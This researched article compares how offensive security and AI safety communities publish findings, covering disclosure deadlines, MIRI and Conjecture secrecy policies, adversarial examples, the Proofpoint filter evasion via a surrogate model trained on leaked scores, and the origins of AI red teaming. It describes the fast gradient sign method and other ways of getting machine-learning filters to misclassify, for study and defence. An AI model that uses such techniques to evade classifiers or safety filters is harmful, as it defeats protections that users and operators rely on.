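# How offensive security and AI safety research exchange knowledge

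## Two communities and how each makes its findings public

Offensive security is the practice of finding weaknesses in computer systems by attacking them, with permission or in the public interest. AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either because someone misuses them or because people lose control of them. Alignment is the part of this research concerned with making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. People in both fields look for ways complicated systems go wrong, but the two fields publish in different places and for different rewards, and they disagree about when, or whether, a dangerous finding should become public.

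### Hackers, testers and bug hunters

Most people in offensive security test or defend real systems as a job or a hobby, and publish on the side. Some are bug hunters, who pick a product and look for flaws in it, often for a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under set rules. Security Magazine reported in 2020 that HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, had 1,700 companies and government agencies on its platform.

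The best-known gathering is DEF CON, a hacker conference that first met in Las Vegas in 1993. Its founder, Jeff Moss, later added Black Hat, a more expensive event for people whose employers pay. In HackerOne's *Hacker AFK*, the veteran tester Jason Haddix recalls that Black Hat was the "Suit" venue and that DEF CON became "a touch softer" once hackers could get legal jobs. BSides events are cheaper, local conferences run by volunteers in many cities.

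An offensive security practitioner can present a finding in a talk, post a write-up explaining how they found the flaw and what an attacker could do with it, or release a tool that repeats the attack. A flaw in a software product can also get a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Write-ups and tools don't go through journal-style peer review. Practitioners look for a working demonstration instead, and they tend to give little attention to a claim without one, however good the argument.

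Penetration testing firms do much of the paid work in offensive security, and most of what they learn is never published. A penetration test is a time-limited attack on a client's system that ends in a report, which is usually confidential. The report lists ways into the client's network, often with instructions, and clients can take months to fix the flaws and never fix some of them. The contract that permits the attack usually also forbids the testers to disclose what they find, so a tester who publishes risks a lawsuit and the firm's future work. Many findings, such as a reused password or a badly configured server, are specific to one client and get no CVE because they aren't flaws in a product that anyone else runs.

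Some of the knowledge gets out in other ways. Testers who find a flaw in a widely used product can report it to the maker if the client agrees. Firms publish statistics pooled from many tests, and conference speakers describe past tests without naming the client. But outsiders can't check these accounts, and researchers can't cite a report that stays in a client's files. Someone who has been paid to spend a year breaking into companies' AI assistants may well know of ways they fail that have never been published.

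### Machine learning, safety teams and academic security

AI safety research looks more like an ordinary academic field. University machine learning researchers post papers on arXiv, a free server where papers appear before peer review or without it, and submit them to conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. So do nonprofits, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and safety teams at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies also publish system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how its developer tested it and what the tests found. Each company decides what goes into its cards, which include results from red teaming, a practice the companies adopted from security.

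AI safety researchers also publish in two more unusual places, the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong began in 2009 as a group blog about reasoning and has hosted arguments about AI risk ever since. The Alignment Forum is smaller and accepts posts only from approved members, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Some posts could pass for conference papers, while others make claims about systems that nobody has built yet, which a DEF CON audience would want to see demonstrated.

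Academic security sits somewhere between the hackers and the machine learning researchers. Its members break real systems, as practitioners do, but they do it to write papers, and reviewers want a lesson that will still be useful after the bug is fixed. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that such "attack papers" used to be controversial but are now common. A good one is supposed to offer some insight beyond the attack, such as a fix.

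Academic security also has written rules, while practitioners mostly follow customs. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) gives examples. For its 2025 meeting, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy told authors that warning the affected company 45 to 90 days before publication would satisfy their ethical obligations. It took the 45 days from the policy of CERT, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and the 90 days from Google's bug-hunting team. USENIX Security, another leading venue, warned that it might reject papers whose authors had told nobody about a vulnerability and had no convincing ethical reason for waiting.

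Still, academics and practitioners don't necessarily know each other well. Goerzen and Coleman recount in *Hacking Security* that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, began his keynote at USENIX Security in 2019 by admitting he was nervous, saying, "This is not my normal crowd."

The usual rewards look roughly like this:

| Who | Where findings appear | Payment and employment | Reputation | Influence on an AI lab's decisions |
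|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug hunters, independent hackers | Write-ups, tools, talks, CVEs | Bounties, job offers | Among peers | A fix, if the lab accepts the report |
| Penetration testers | Confidential reports, a few talks | Salary or client fees | Mostly within the trade | Only when the lab is the client |
| Academic security researchers | Refereed attack papers | Salary, grants | Citations | A fix before publication, at best |
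| Academic machine learning researchers | Preprints, conference papers | Salary, grants, lab jobs | Citations | Labs may adopt a method or a test |
| Lab safety teams and institutes | System cards, papers, posts | Salary | Citations, standing in the field | Direct for lab staff; by agreement for institutes |
| Independent alignment researchers | LessWrong, Alignment Forum | Grants, lab jobs | Among readers, some of them lab staff | Through those readers |

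In these two communities, only bug hunters are paid per finding, and that shapes what they look for. A general insight into why models fail, with no particular product to fix, would probably earn them nothing, even though it could establish an academic's career.

### From Bugtraq to deadlines

People argued about publishing weaknesses before computers existed. Locksmiths debated it in the nineteenth century, and in 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall and colleagues identify Kerckhoffs as the source of the security community's long dislike of "security by obscurity", the hope that hiding a design will protect it.

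In the early 1990s, software companies mostly preferred to keep security flaws secret. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an electronic mailing list, in response to what many saw as the failings of the official channels, particularly CERT. Its policy was full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. By February 2000 the list had more than 40,000 subscribers.

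Hackers used full disclosure to pressure companies into fixing flaws. According to Goerzen and Coleman, companies often told hackers who reported flaws privately that the problem was "theoretical", while telling customers that hackers were the only real threat. The hacker group L0pht took "making the theoretical practical" as its motto. Everyone knew that publishing a flaw made the attack available to criminals, but it also gave the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly and let system administrators protect themselves in the meantime. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released a tool that let even unskilled people take remote control of Windows machines, and Microsoft blamed the hackers.

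The pressure slowly worked. In 2000 the L0pht merged into @stake, a security firm that advertised the hackers on its payroll and where Stamos worked early in his career. Within a few years Microsoft was recruiting from the people it had denounced. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman credit this change to full disclosure and a deliberate campaign by hackers to remake their public image.

Once hackers and companies began talking to each other, they agreed on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. People called it "responsible disclosure" until Microsoft asked for a name that didn't imply other approaches were irresponsible. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010), written for Google's security team, described vendors under the early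 version as typically fixing the flaw "at some later date", which let a reluctant company delay the fix for a long time.

Project Zero, the Google team that looks for flaws in Google's own software and other companies', made 90 days the most commonly cited disclosure deadline. Since 2021 it has allowed vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. In July 2025 the team began a trial that puts more public pressure on vendors. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but doesn't describe the flaw itself (Willis, 2025).

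In 2009 the well-known researchers Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov launched a campaign called "No More Free Bugs", arguing that companies were profiting from unpaid work. Bounties became more common, but many programmes pay only if the finder stays quiet until the company agrees to publication, so some findings that would once have gone to a mailing list now stay with the company. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* counts bounties among the reasons for the slow decline of the Bugtraq mailing list, which fell silent in 2021.

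The 90-day convention is now breaking down because of AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers with language models are more likely to find the same flaws independently. Attackers can also work backwards from a patch to the flaw almost immediately, which makes the extra 30 days useless or even harmful. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

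Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets disclosure deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027. OpenAI has focused instead on who learns of a flaw first, and its plan lets the maintainers of the affected software decide, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

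Supporters of full disclosure always said that waiting to publish a bug only makes sense if nobody else knows about it. That was debatable in 1993 and is much harder to dispute now, so shortening the deadlines concedes part of their case. In August 2026 Bugtraq came back under a new owner, Jonathan Brossard, who promised "full disclosure, researcher-first, no corporate filter". Moss welcomed its return, writing "I believe the bug belongs to the finder" in a post quoted in SecurityFocus' *Bugtraq Is Back*.

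### Withholding as a default

Some alignment researchers keep their results private by default. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected the release to have a specific safety benefit (MIRI, 2018).

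The main reason was that nobody can tell in advance what an insight about alignment will be good for. Nate Soares, then the institute's director, said that alignment insights might be like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds that makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. If so, the institute should spread them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Publishing insights of that kind could help somebody build a powerful AI system before anyone knows how to control it. Since it can take years to find out which kind an insight is, Soares argued for delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

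Another reason was psychological. Researchers who expected to publish reported flinching away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and said they thought more freely at closed retreats. This is self-report from a small group, and Soares said the post was meant to explain a decision, not to compel agreement. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the step was useful, if only because it would generate data on what happens to an organisation that tries it.

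Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) turned the same instinct into company rules. Conjecture, an AI company founded to work on alignment, was worried about information that brings forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Staff had to mark every project secret, private or public, and anything on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum counted as public. The policy covered even the company's interest in a known technique for training networks faster. Conjecture argued for sharing secrets with few people because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people independently has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

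Under coordinated disclosure, Project Zero publishes a flaw when the deadline passes, whether or not the vendor agrees. Conjecture had no such deadline, and making a private project public required the consent of everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

Security researchers can publish flaws in detail partly because they have a vendor to notify first. Other fields may have reason to be more cautious. Kaufman (2023) argues in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* that habits that work well in computing, such as publishing in detail after 90 days, would be dangerous in biology, because a pathogen has no vendor and a specific fix can take years. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether defenders can act on it, and how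 easily a fix spreads. All three criteria favor publishing software flaws, which are fairly easy to rediscover and can often be fixed by a patch that takes only weeks to write and then installs itself. The same criteria may not favor publishing AI research.

Shevlane and Dafoe also show that AI researchers had been borrowing freely from security without checking whether its ideas suited AI. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Critics then used arguments from security against OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who rebuilt the model, pointed out that software flaws often stay secret for only about a month.

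Their conclusion that openness probably protects less in AI than in software seems right for research that makes models more capable. They wrote about misuse, while the institute feared speeding up the whole field, but neither problem can be patched. The conclusion is weaker for ordinary flaws in a deployed product, because its maker can act on them. For those flaws, Hall and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that secrecy gives a false sense of safety, although the rules for reporting a flaw in an AI model remain unsettled. The software side of the comparison is also dated, since Silvanovich now treats the gap between releasing a patch and installing it as a danger in itself.

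It is hard to say how widespread the instinct to withhold research is. Two small organisations put it in writing, but plenty of safety research is published openly. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that those who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to support reviewing research before publication. This is a correlation, but it is in the expected direction.

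### What "AI security" means, and to whom

AI security usually means protecting AI systems from attackers. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want to keep that meaning and distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which reveals whether noise on the line has garbled the message. An eavesdropper can alter the message and recompute the checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect tampering.

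People ignore this distinction in practice. As Lin and colleagues point out, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety problem. Security practitioners also disagree about the scope of their field. In the 2019 keynote, Stamos drew a triangle with "InfoSec" as the small tip and "Abuse" as the large base, where abuse meant harm done by using a product exactly as it was built. AI safety researchers would class much of this abuse as misuse.

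The founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian AI security company, says people use "AI security" to mean three different things. It can mean protecting AI systems from outside attack, which is the founder's own work, or using AI to attack or defend ordinary software. In AI safety circles, the founder says, it mostly means protecting the leading labs so that China in particular can't steal their models. Developers patch ordinary code that leaks data, but a model that leaks data may need retraining or new standing instructions, and sometimes its owner has to accept the risk. The founder worries that the focus on guarding the labs will draw attention away from whether the technology itself is secure.

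This is one practitioner's account, but the founder was acting technical director of an AI unit in Australia's signals intelligence agency and did doctoral work on attacks against machine learning. The founder also suggests why the two communities read different things. Security professionals read security blogs, watch security YouTube channels and go to BSides conferences. They rarely read LessWrong, and the AI material that does reach them seldom deals with catastrophic risk. Years of vendors selling feeble products as AI have made many of them dismissive of the subject. Employers pay them to stop this week's ransomware and satisfy auditors, and training budgets go to the same work. AI safety people, meanwhile, have tended to regard work on today's business systems as too short-term to matter.

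The founder sells a course on AI security and admits the possible bias. The founder reports that participants routinely finish it alarmed about AI safety, which suggests that they had lacked exposure to the subject more than sympathy for it, though people who sign up for such a course are not a random sample. Meeting places have also been scarce. The founder did not see more than a handful of AI security professionals in one room until the AI Security Forum in 2023.

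## Adversarial examples: the attacks researchers studied and the attacks that happened

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives an example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. A network classifies a picture of a tabby cat as a cat with 88% confidence, and after the change it classifies the picture as guacamole with 99% confidence.

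Thousands of papers followed, and many described adversarial images as a security threat. Many practitioners were unimpressed, because the attackers they dealt with got past machine learning systems in much simpler ways.

### Computing an adversarial example

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, developers measure its error, called the loss, on examples whose labels they know. They compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and adjust every parameter slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can do nearly the same calculation. As Carlini puts it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." The attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the input to raise the loss.

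Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, such as an image's pixel values, and x′ is the adversarial example. L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is a list with one number per pixel, showing how the loss responds to that pixel. Taking the sign keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. The attacker picks ε, the most that any pixel may change, and moves every pixel by that amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

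A linear model shows why such small changes add up. Suppose a spam filter computes a score from 1,000 features of a message, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and blocks the message if the score is above zero. An attacker moves every feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score. Each move lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 moves lower it by 1.0. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the moves would cancel out and the score would typically shift by about 0.03. With 10 features instead of 1,000, even the best choice of directions would lower the score by only 0.01.

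Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for small changes to an image's many pixels to add up to a large change in the output. In one of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. By 2016 most researchers accepted this explanation, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). The explanation may still be wrong, even though the attack based on it works. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that real networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the explanation assumes.

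An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient exactly. Researchers call the setting where the attacker has them white-box. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker then has to estimate from the outputs how to change the input, or train a copy of the model and attack the copy.

### What happened to deployed filters

Spammers were evading filters long before anyone fooled an image classifier with adversarial examples. Musser, Lohn and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), the report of a workshop of security practitioners and academics, that attempts to get past spam filters go back decades.

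Will Pearce, who tested companies' defences for a living, published a typical trick in September 2018. According to the summary on NetSPI's *Will Pearce* page, a tiny change to a document file got it past some mail filters explicitly set to block that type of file. Several vendors confirmed the problem. The trick needed no knowledge of any model. Two months later, Pearce showed how attackers could use machine learning to recognise a sandbox, an isolated machine on which defenders run suspicious programs.

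In 2019 Pearce and Nick Landers attacked a filter that did use machine learning. Proofpoint's email protection product scored incoming messages and left the scores in the email headers, technical lines that most recipients never look at. Pearce and Landers collected the scores and used them to train a copy of Proofpoint's model. By studying the copy, they learned how to write malicious emails that the real filter would score favourably. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, the researchers worked at Silent Break Security.

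They announced the finding the way hackers usually do, with a talk at the DerbyCon conference and a public code repository. They also got a CVE identifier for the flaw. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019 and links to the slides, the code and two pages from Proofpoint. The entry appeared in March 2020 and gives no date for when Proofpoint learned of the flaw, so it doesn't show whether the company or the conference audience heard first. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a Spanish government listing, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

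Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, which runs machine learning events at DEF CON, calls this "the world's first ML CVE" in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. His description is reasonable if it covers only attacks on what a model has learned, which is what Pearce and Landers exploited. Academic researchers had already obtained three CVE numbers by 2017 for bugs in machine learning programs, but those bugs were in the software around a model. That work also reached hackers as an AI Village talk, *Summoning Demons*.

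The case also fits awkwardly under the heading of adversarial examples, although AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, classes it as one. An attacker using this method has no original email to stay close to and no need to keep any change invisible, because the email only has to arrive and achieve its purpose.

Eleven days before the Proofpoint entry appeared, CERT's coordination centre, CERT/CC, had published a note on adversarial examples in general. It described them as a vulnerability in the standard way of training neural networks, so there was no particular vendor to notify, and the centre knew of no practical solution. It recommended training models on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but still possible, and adding other defences around the model. Security's reporting system was better suited to the Proofpoint flaw, because there was a vendor to notify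 and that vendor could at least stop disclosing its scores.

MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains security catalogues, made the Proofpoint finding a case study in ATLAS, its collection of attacks on AI systems. By 2021 Pearce was a red team lead at Microsoft and was speaking at Black Hat with Giorgio Severi, a doctoral student. One of their slides in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reads "I get my POCs on arXiv" (a POC is a proof of concept, or working demonstration). So at least one practitioner was reading academic papers for usable attacks. The slides don't connect Pearce's job to the Proofpoint finding, though the finding may have helped.

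Proofpoint later sponsored student projects on the same problem. In Harvey Mudd College's *Defending NLP Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a team built a system for testing email classifiers against messages that attackers had altered but people could still read. A second team continued the work the following year. The college's descriptions of the projects don't mention the CVE.

### Toy games and missing attackers

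Cattell recalls that people at AI Village often complained that the threat models in academic papers did not apply to the real world. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and do. Some machine learning researchers had the same complaint. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most papers proposing defences were about "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Goodfellow, who had helped invent the fast gradient sign method, was a co-author.

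They found the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a random input that the model handles correctly and may change it only by a limited amount, usually measured as a mathematical distance between the two lists of pixel values. Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers have to preserve, and looked for an example of each case:

| What the attacker's input must do | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
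|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | No convincing example found |
| Keep the content of a given original | A pirated boxing match that gets past a copyright filter |
| Look ordinary to people nearby | A disguise that defeats face recognition while guards watch |
| Carry a particular payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

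People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping and a strange border, so the pirate has no reason to make the changes invisible. The distance researchers usually use to measure changes to an image is also a poor measure of visibility. A sideways shift of one pixel is hard to see, but it produces a large distance in almost any image.

The most common example in the defence papers was a stop sign, subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could simply knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather. Signs also fall over by themselves, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

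Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model makes an ordinary mistake. Many published defences made models less accurate on ordinary inputs, which made this attack easier. They then tested a well-known defence for a handwritten-digit classifier, which had survived many attacks within the usual rules. When they altered only the background of each image, so that a person could still read the digit, the classifier got every one wrong. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also worked well, typically after six tries and without access to the model.

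Goodfellow disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. He argued that an attacker cares less about how many mistakes a model makes than about whether the mistakes are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The fast gradient sign method reliably finds such mistakes, even though they make up a tiny share of possible inputs. This seems right, but it doesn't identify an attacker who needs a change to be invisible.

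Gilmer and colleagues recommended starting from attacks that already happen. Spammers, for example, misspelled the words that filters looked for, and Gilmer and colleagues praised a paper that presented a filter built to withstand this. Researchers had studied spam and malware this way for years, but the newer work on image classifiers was mostly not closely connected to that research. Some of the knowledge that the newer researchers lacked was therefore already in the academic literature.

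The 2018 argument rested mainly on examples, and the researchers who made it called their scenarios sketches. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for real attackers. The project grew out of a July 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The team included researchers and practitioners, among them Hyrum Anderson, who had joined Microsoft in 2020 to lead its AI red team.

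*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* reports a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. The search found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. The team then asked a security company for data from the phishing detector it was running for customers. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest, and the project's page has screenshots of 100 evasive pages, which used tricks that had been around for decades.

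In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they already knew about phishing. The winners were the last to submit, after the third-placed team had submitted first. Academic papers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time and skill.

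Real systems are also more complicated than the models in papers. In Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, the first layers block attempts to send large numbers of queries, each layer combines machine learning with other methods, and the result doesn't appear immediately. An attacker has to get past every layer and learns little from each attempt. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and only three of these gave a cost in dollars.

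This is good evidence that attackers usually have easier options, but it doesn't show that nobody computes gradients. The phishing sample came from one company and contained pages the detector was unsure about. A successful gradient attack can leave a model confident in the wrong answer, as it did in Goodfellow's test, so a page like that would never have reached the experts. The incident database can only include attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap at the end of their conference slides, answering their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)." That same year, Musser and colleagues also placed most attacks in research settings but mentioned some evidence of hackers exploiting deep learning systems.

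Later researchers have used the finding in different ways. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies systems that watch networks for intruders, treats it as a reason to avoid resource-intensive defences, since outsiders can't see the model's gradients and simpler attacks are more practical. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. Gradients would then be a faster way to find weaknesses that an attacker could also find by repeated guessing. How long the guessing would take depends on how many guesses the system allows, and Facebook's first layers exist to keep that number small.

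### What a worst case is good for

Research on adversarial examples has had two aims from the start. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum et al., 2023) distinguishes work on securing models from work on what models learn. A network that labels new photographs accurately but mistakes a cat for guacamole may be relying on patterns that have little to do with cats, which is worth knowing even if no criminal ever exploits it. Goodfellow made a similar point in a footnote to the 2018 paper, defending research on tiny changes to inputs as basic science that might later help with security.

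This second aim matters more to AI safety researchers. Carlini told the alignment audience that nobody is going to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, and that "This is not a real threat." The example mattered because it pointed to something fundamental about all machine learning models. Making a model look aligned on ordinary inputs is fairly easy, but safety researchers want it to behave well in the worst case, and an adversary is a good way to estimate the worst case. If someone deliberately trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model is unlikely to deceive users by accident.

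This reasoning holds only if the adversary can try everything that might happen by accident. The digit classifier withstood attackers who could make only small changes, but a line across the image still defeated it. Testing it only against attackers confined to the usual rules would have badly underestimated the worst case. So the criticism of unrealistic threat models matters to safety researchers too, even if they don't care whether real attackers compute gradients.

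Carlini presented the field's history as a warning. Researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years on a problem that a five-year-old can solve, and their progress on a standard set of small images had levelled off. Many defences failed as soon as someone tested them properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that got around seven of the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Some defences only made the gradient hard to compute or follow, which stopped standard attacks but left the weakness in place.

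In the talk, Carlini broke a newer defence, published at a top security conference, by changing one character of code. The attack included with the defence's code made the classifier more accurate instead of less, and the paper gave an argument for why. Carlini's change reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

Defences for image classifiers are straightforward to check, because the goal is easy to write down and the attacker can follow the gradient. Carlini expected language model defences to be harder to check, because nobody has a formula for whether an answer helps someone build a bomb, and because text comes in separate words that an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, later became a standard test for language model defences as well. Carlini advised alignment researchers to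 choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first.

### Who hears about these attacks, and who publishes them

There is little direct evidence on how much of this research reaches people who build and run machine learning systems. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning, recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni board. Five of the 12 had come across vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Eight had worked with neural networks, and when asked which attack on such a network was most likely, five chose poisoning (corrupting the training data) and two chose altering the input, which had been the subject of thousands of papers.

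Seven of the 12 said they kept up with threats to machine learning, mostly through social media, blogs and online courses. One read papers from SaTML, the academic conference where Apruzzese and colleagues had presented theirs.

Kakkad and colleagues also report that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning was not. This evidence is weak because they ran six tests on 12 people, and the p-value for machine learning education was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Also, in the questionnaire as printed, the item used to measure concern in these tests is about whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem", not about attacks.

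In their second study, they tried teaching the subject with a capture-the-flag contest. Hackers often train in these contests, where players solve security puzzles to find a hidden string. Fifteen students at Carnegie Mellon University, nearly all with experience of such contests, had 15 minutes for each of two puzzles. In the first, they had to teach a simple model to sort sentences with high confidence, and 12 succeeded. In the second, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would misclassify a cookie, and nobody succeeded. Nine of the 15 had learned about attacking websites from earlier contests, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. Afterwards, more of them thought that machine learning and security were related. Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge that the professional sample was small and skewed heavily towards people from one university,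 so neither study is strong evidence about the industry.

There is more evidence on what academics publish. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of parts of AI security into attacks and defences. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to one. The ratio was 2.10 in security venues (189 attack papers and 90 defence papers) and 1.12 in AI venues (332 and 297). All four leading security conferences published more attack papers than defence papers, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR published slightly more defence papers. Computer vision conferences, where adversarial examples had been a central topic, published far more attack papers.

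Zhang's main explanation is that an attack paper is easier to get right than a defence paper. An attack only has to work on one version of one model, perhaps under favourable conditions. A defence has to hold against many attacks, including ones not yet invented, without making the model slow or inaccurate, and a later paper can always show that it fails. Every new product also gives attackers something new to break. Defences can require changes to hardware or whole production systems, which universities are badly placed to make, and companies that build them have little reason to publish the details.

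One objection is that a field should learn how systems fail before trying to protect them, so a surplus of attacks may be healthy. Zhang accepts this for new topics but doubts it for adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for years, and notes that the gap widened as the field grew between 2017 and 2022. A second objection is that researchers have proposed enough defences, but too few can be deployed. Zhang largely concedes this but argues that defences known only inside companies are not public knowledge of what works.

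The counts depend heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attacks and five defences, lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out a review of defences with mathematical guarantees instead raises it to 1.92. Review authors also pick which papers to cite, and recent work is underrepresented because reviews take time to write. Zhang acknowledges both problems and calls the analysis a first step. The contrast between security and AI venues is more convincing than the overall ratio because it appears at all four security conferences.

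Even so, the larger share of defences in AI venues does not necessarily mean that AI researchers are better at protecting systems. A count like Zhang's gives a broken defence the same weight as a working one, and the seven defences that failed in 2018 had all passed peer review at ICLR.

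## Red teaming: a security practice adopted by AI labs

In security, red teaming is when an organisation hires people to attack it as a real adversary would, to test whether its defences work. AI labs borrowed the name but usually apply it to the narrower task of probing a model for harmful outputs. People in both fields disagree about whether the labs left out the important parts of the practice.

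### From war games to chatbots

The name comes from war games in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams", according to *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to religion as well as warfare. The Catholic Church used to appoint a "devil's advocate" to argue against making someone a saint. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes the original practice as a critical thinking exercise that could challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone had built anything.

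Security firms made red teaming more concrete. A penetration tester usually looks for as many flaws as possible in an agreed system, while a red team has a specific goal, such as reaching customer records, and may try any permitted route to it. The staff responsible for detecting attacks often aren't warned.

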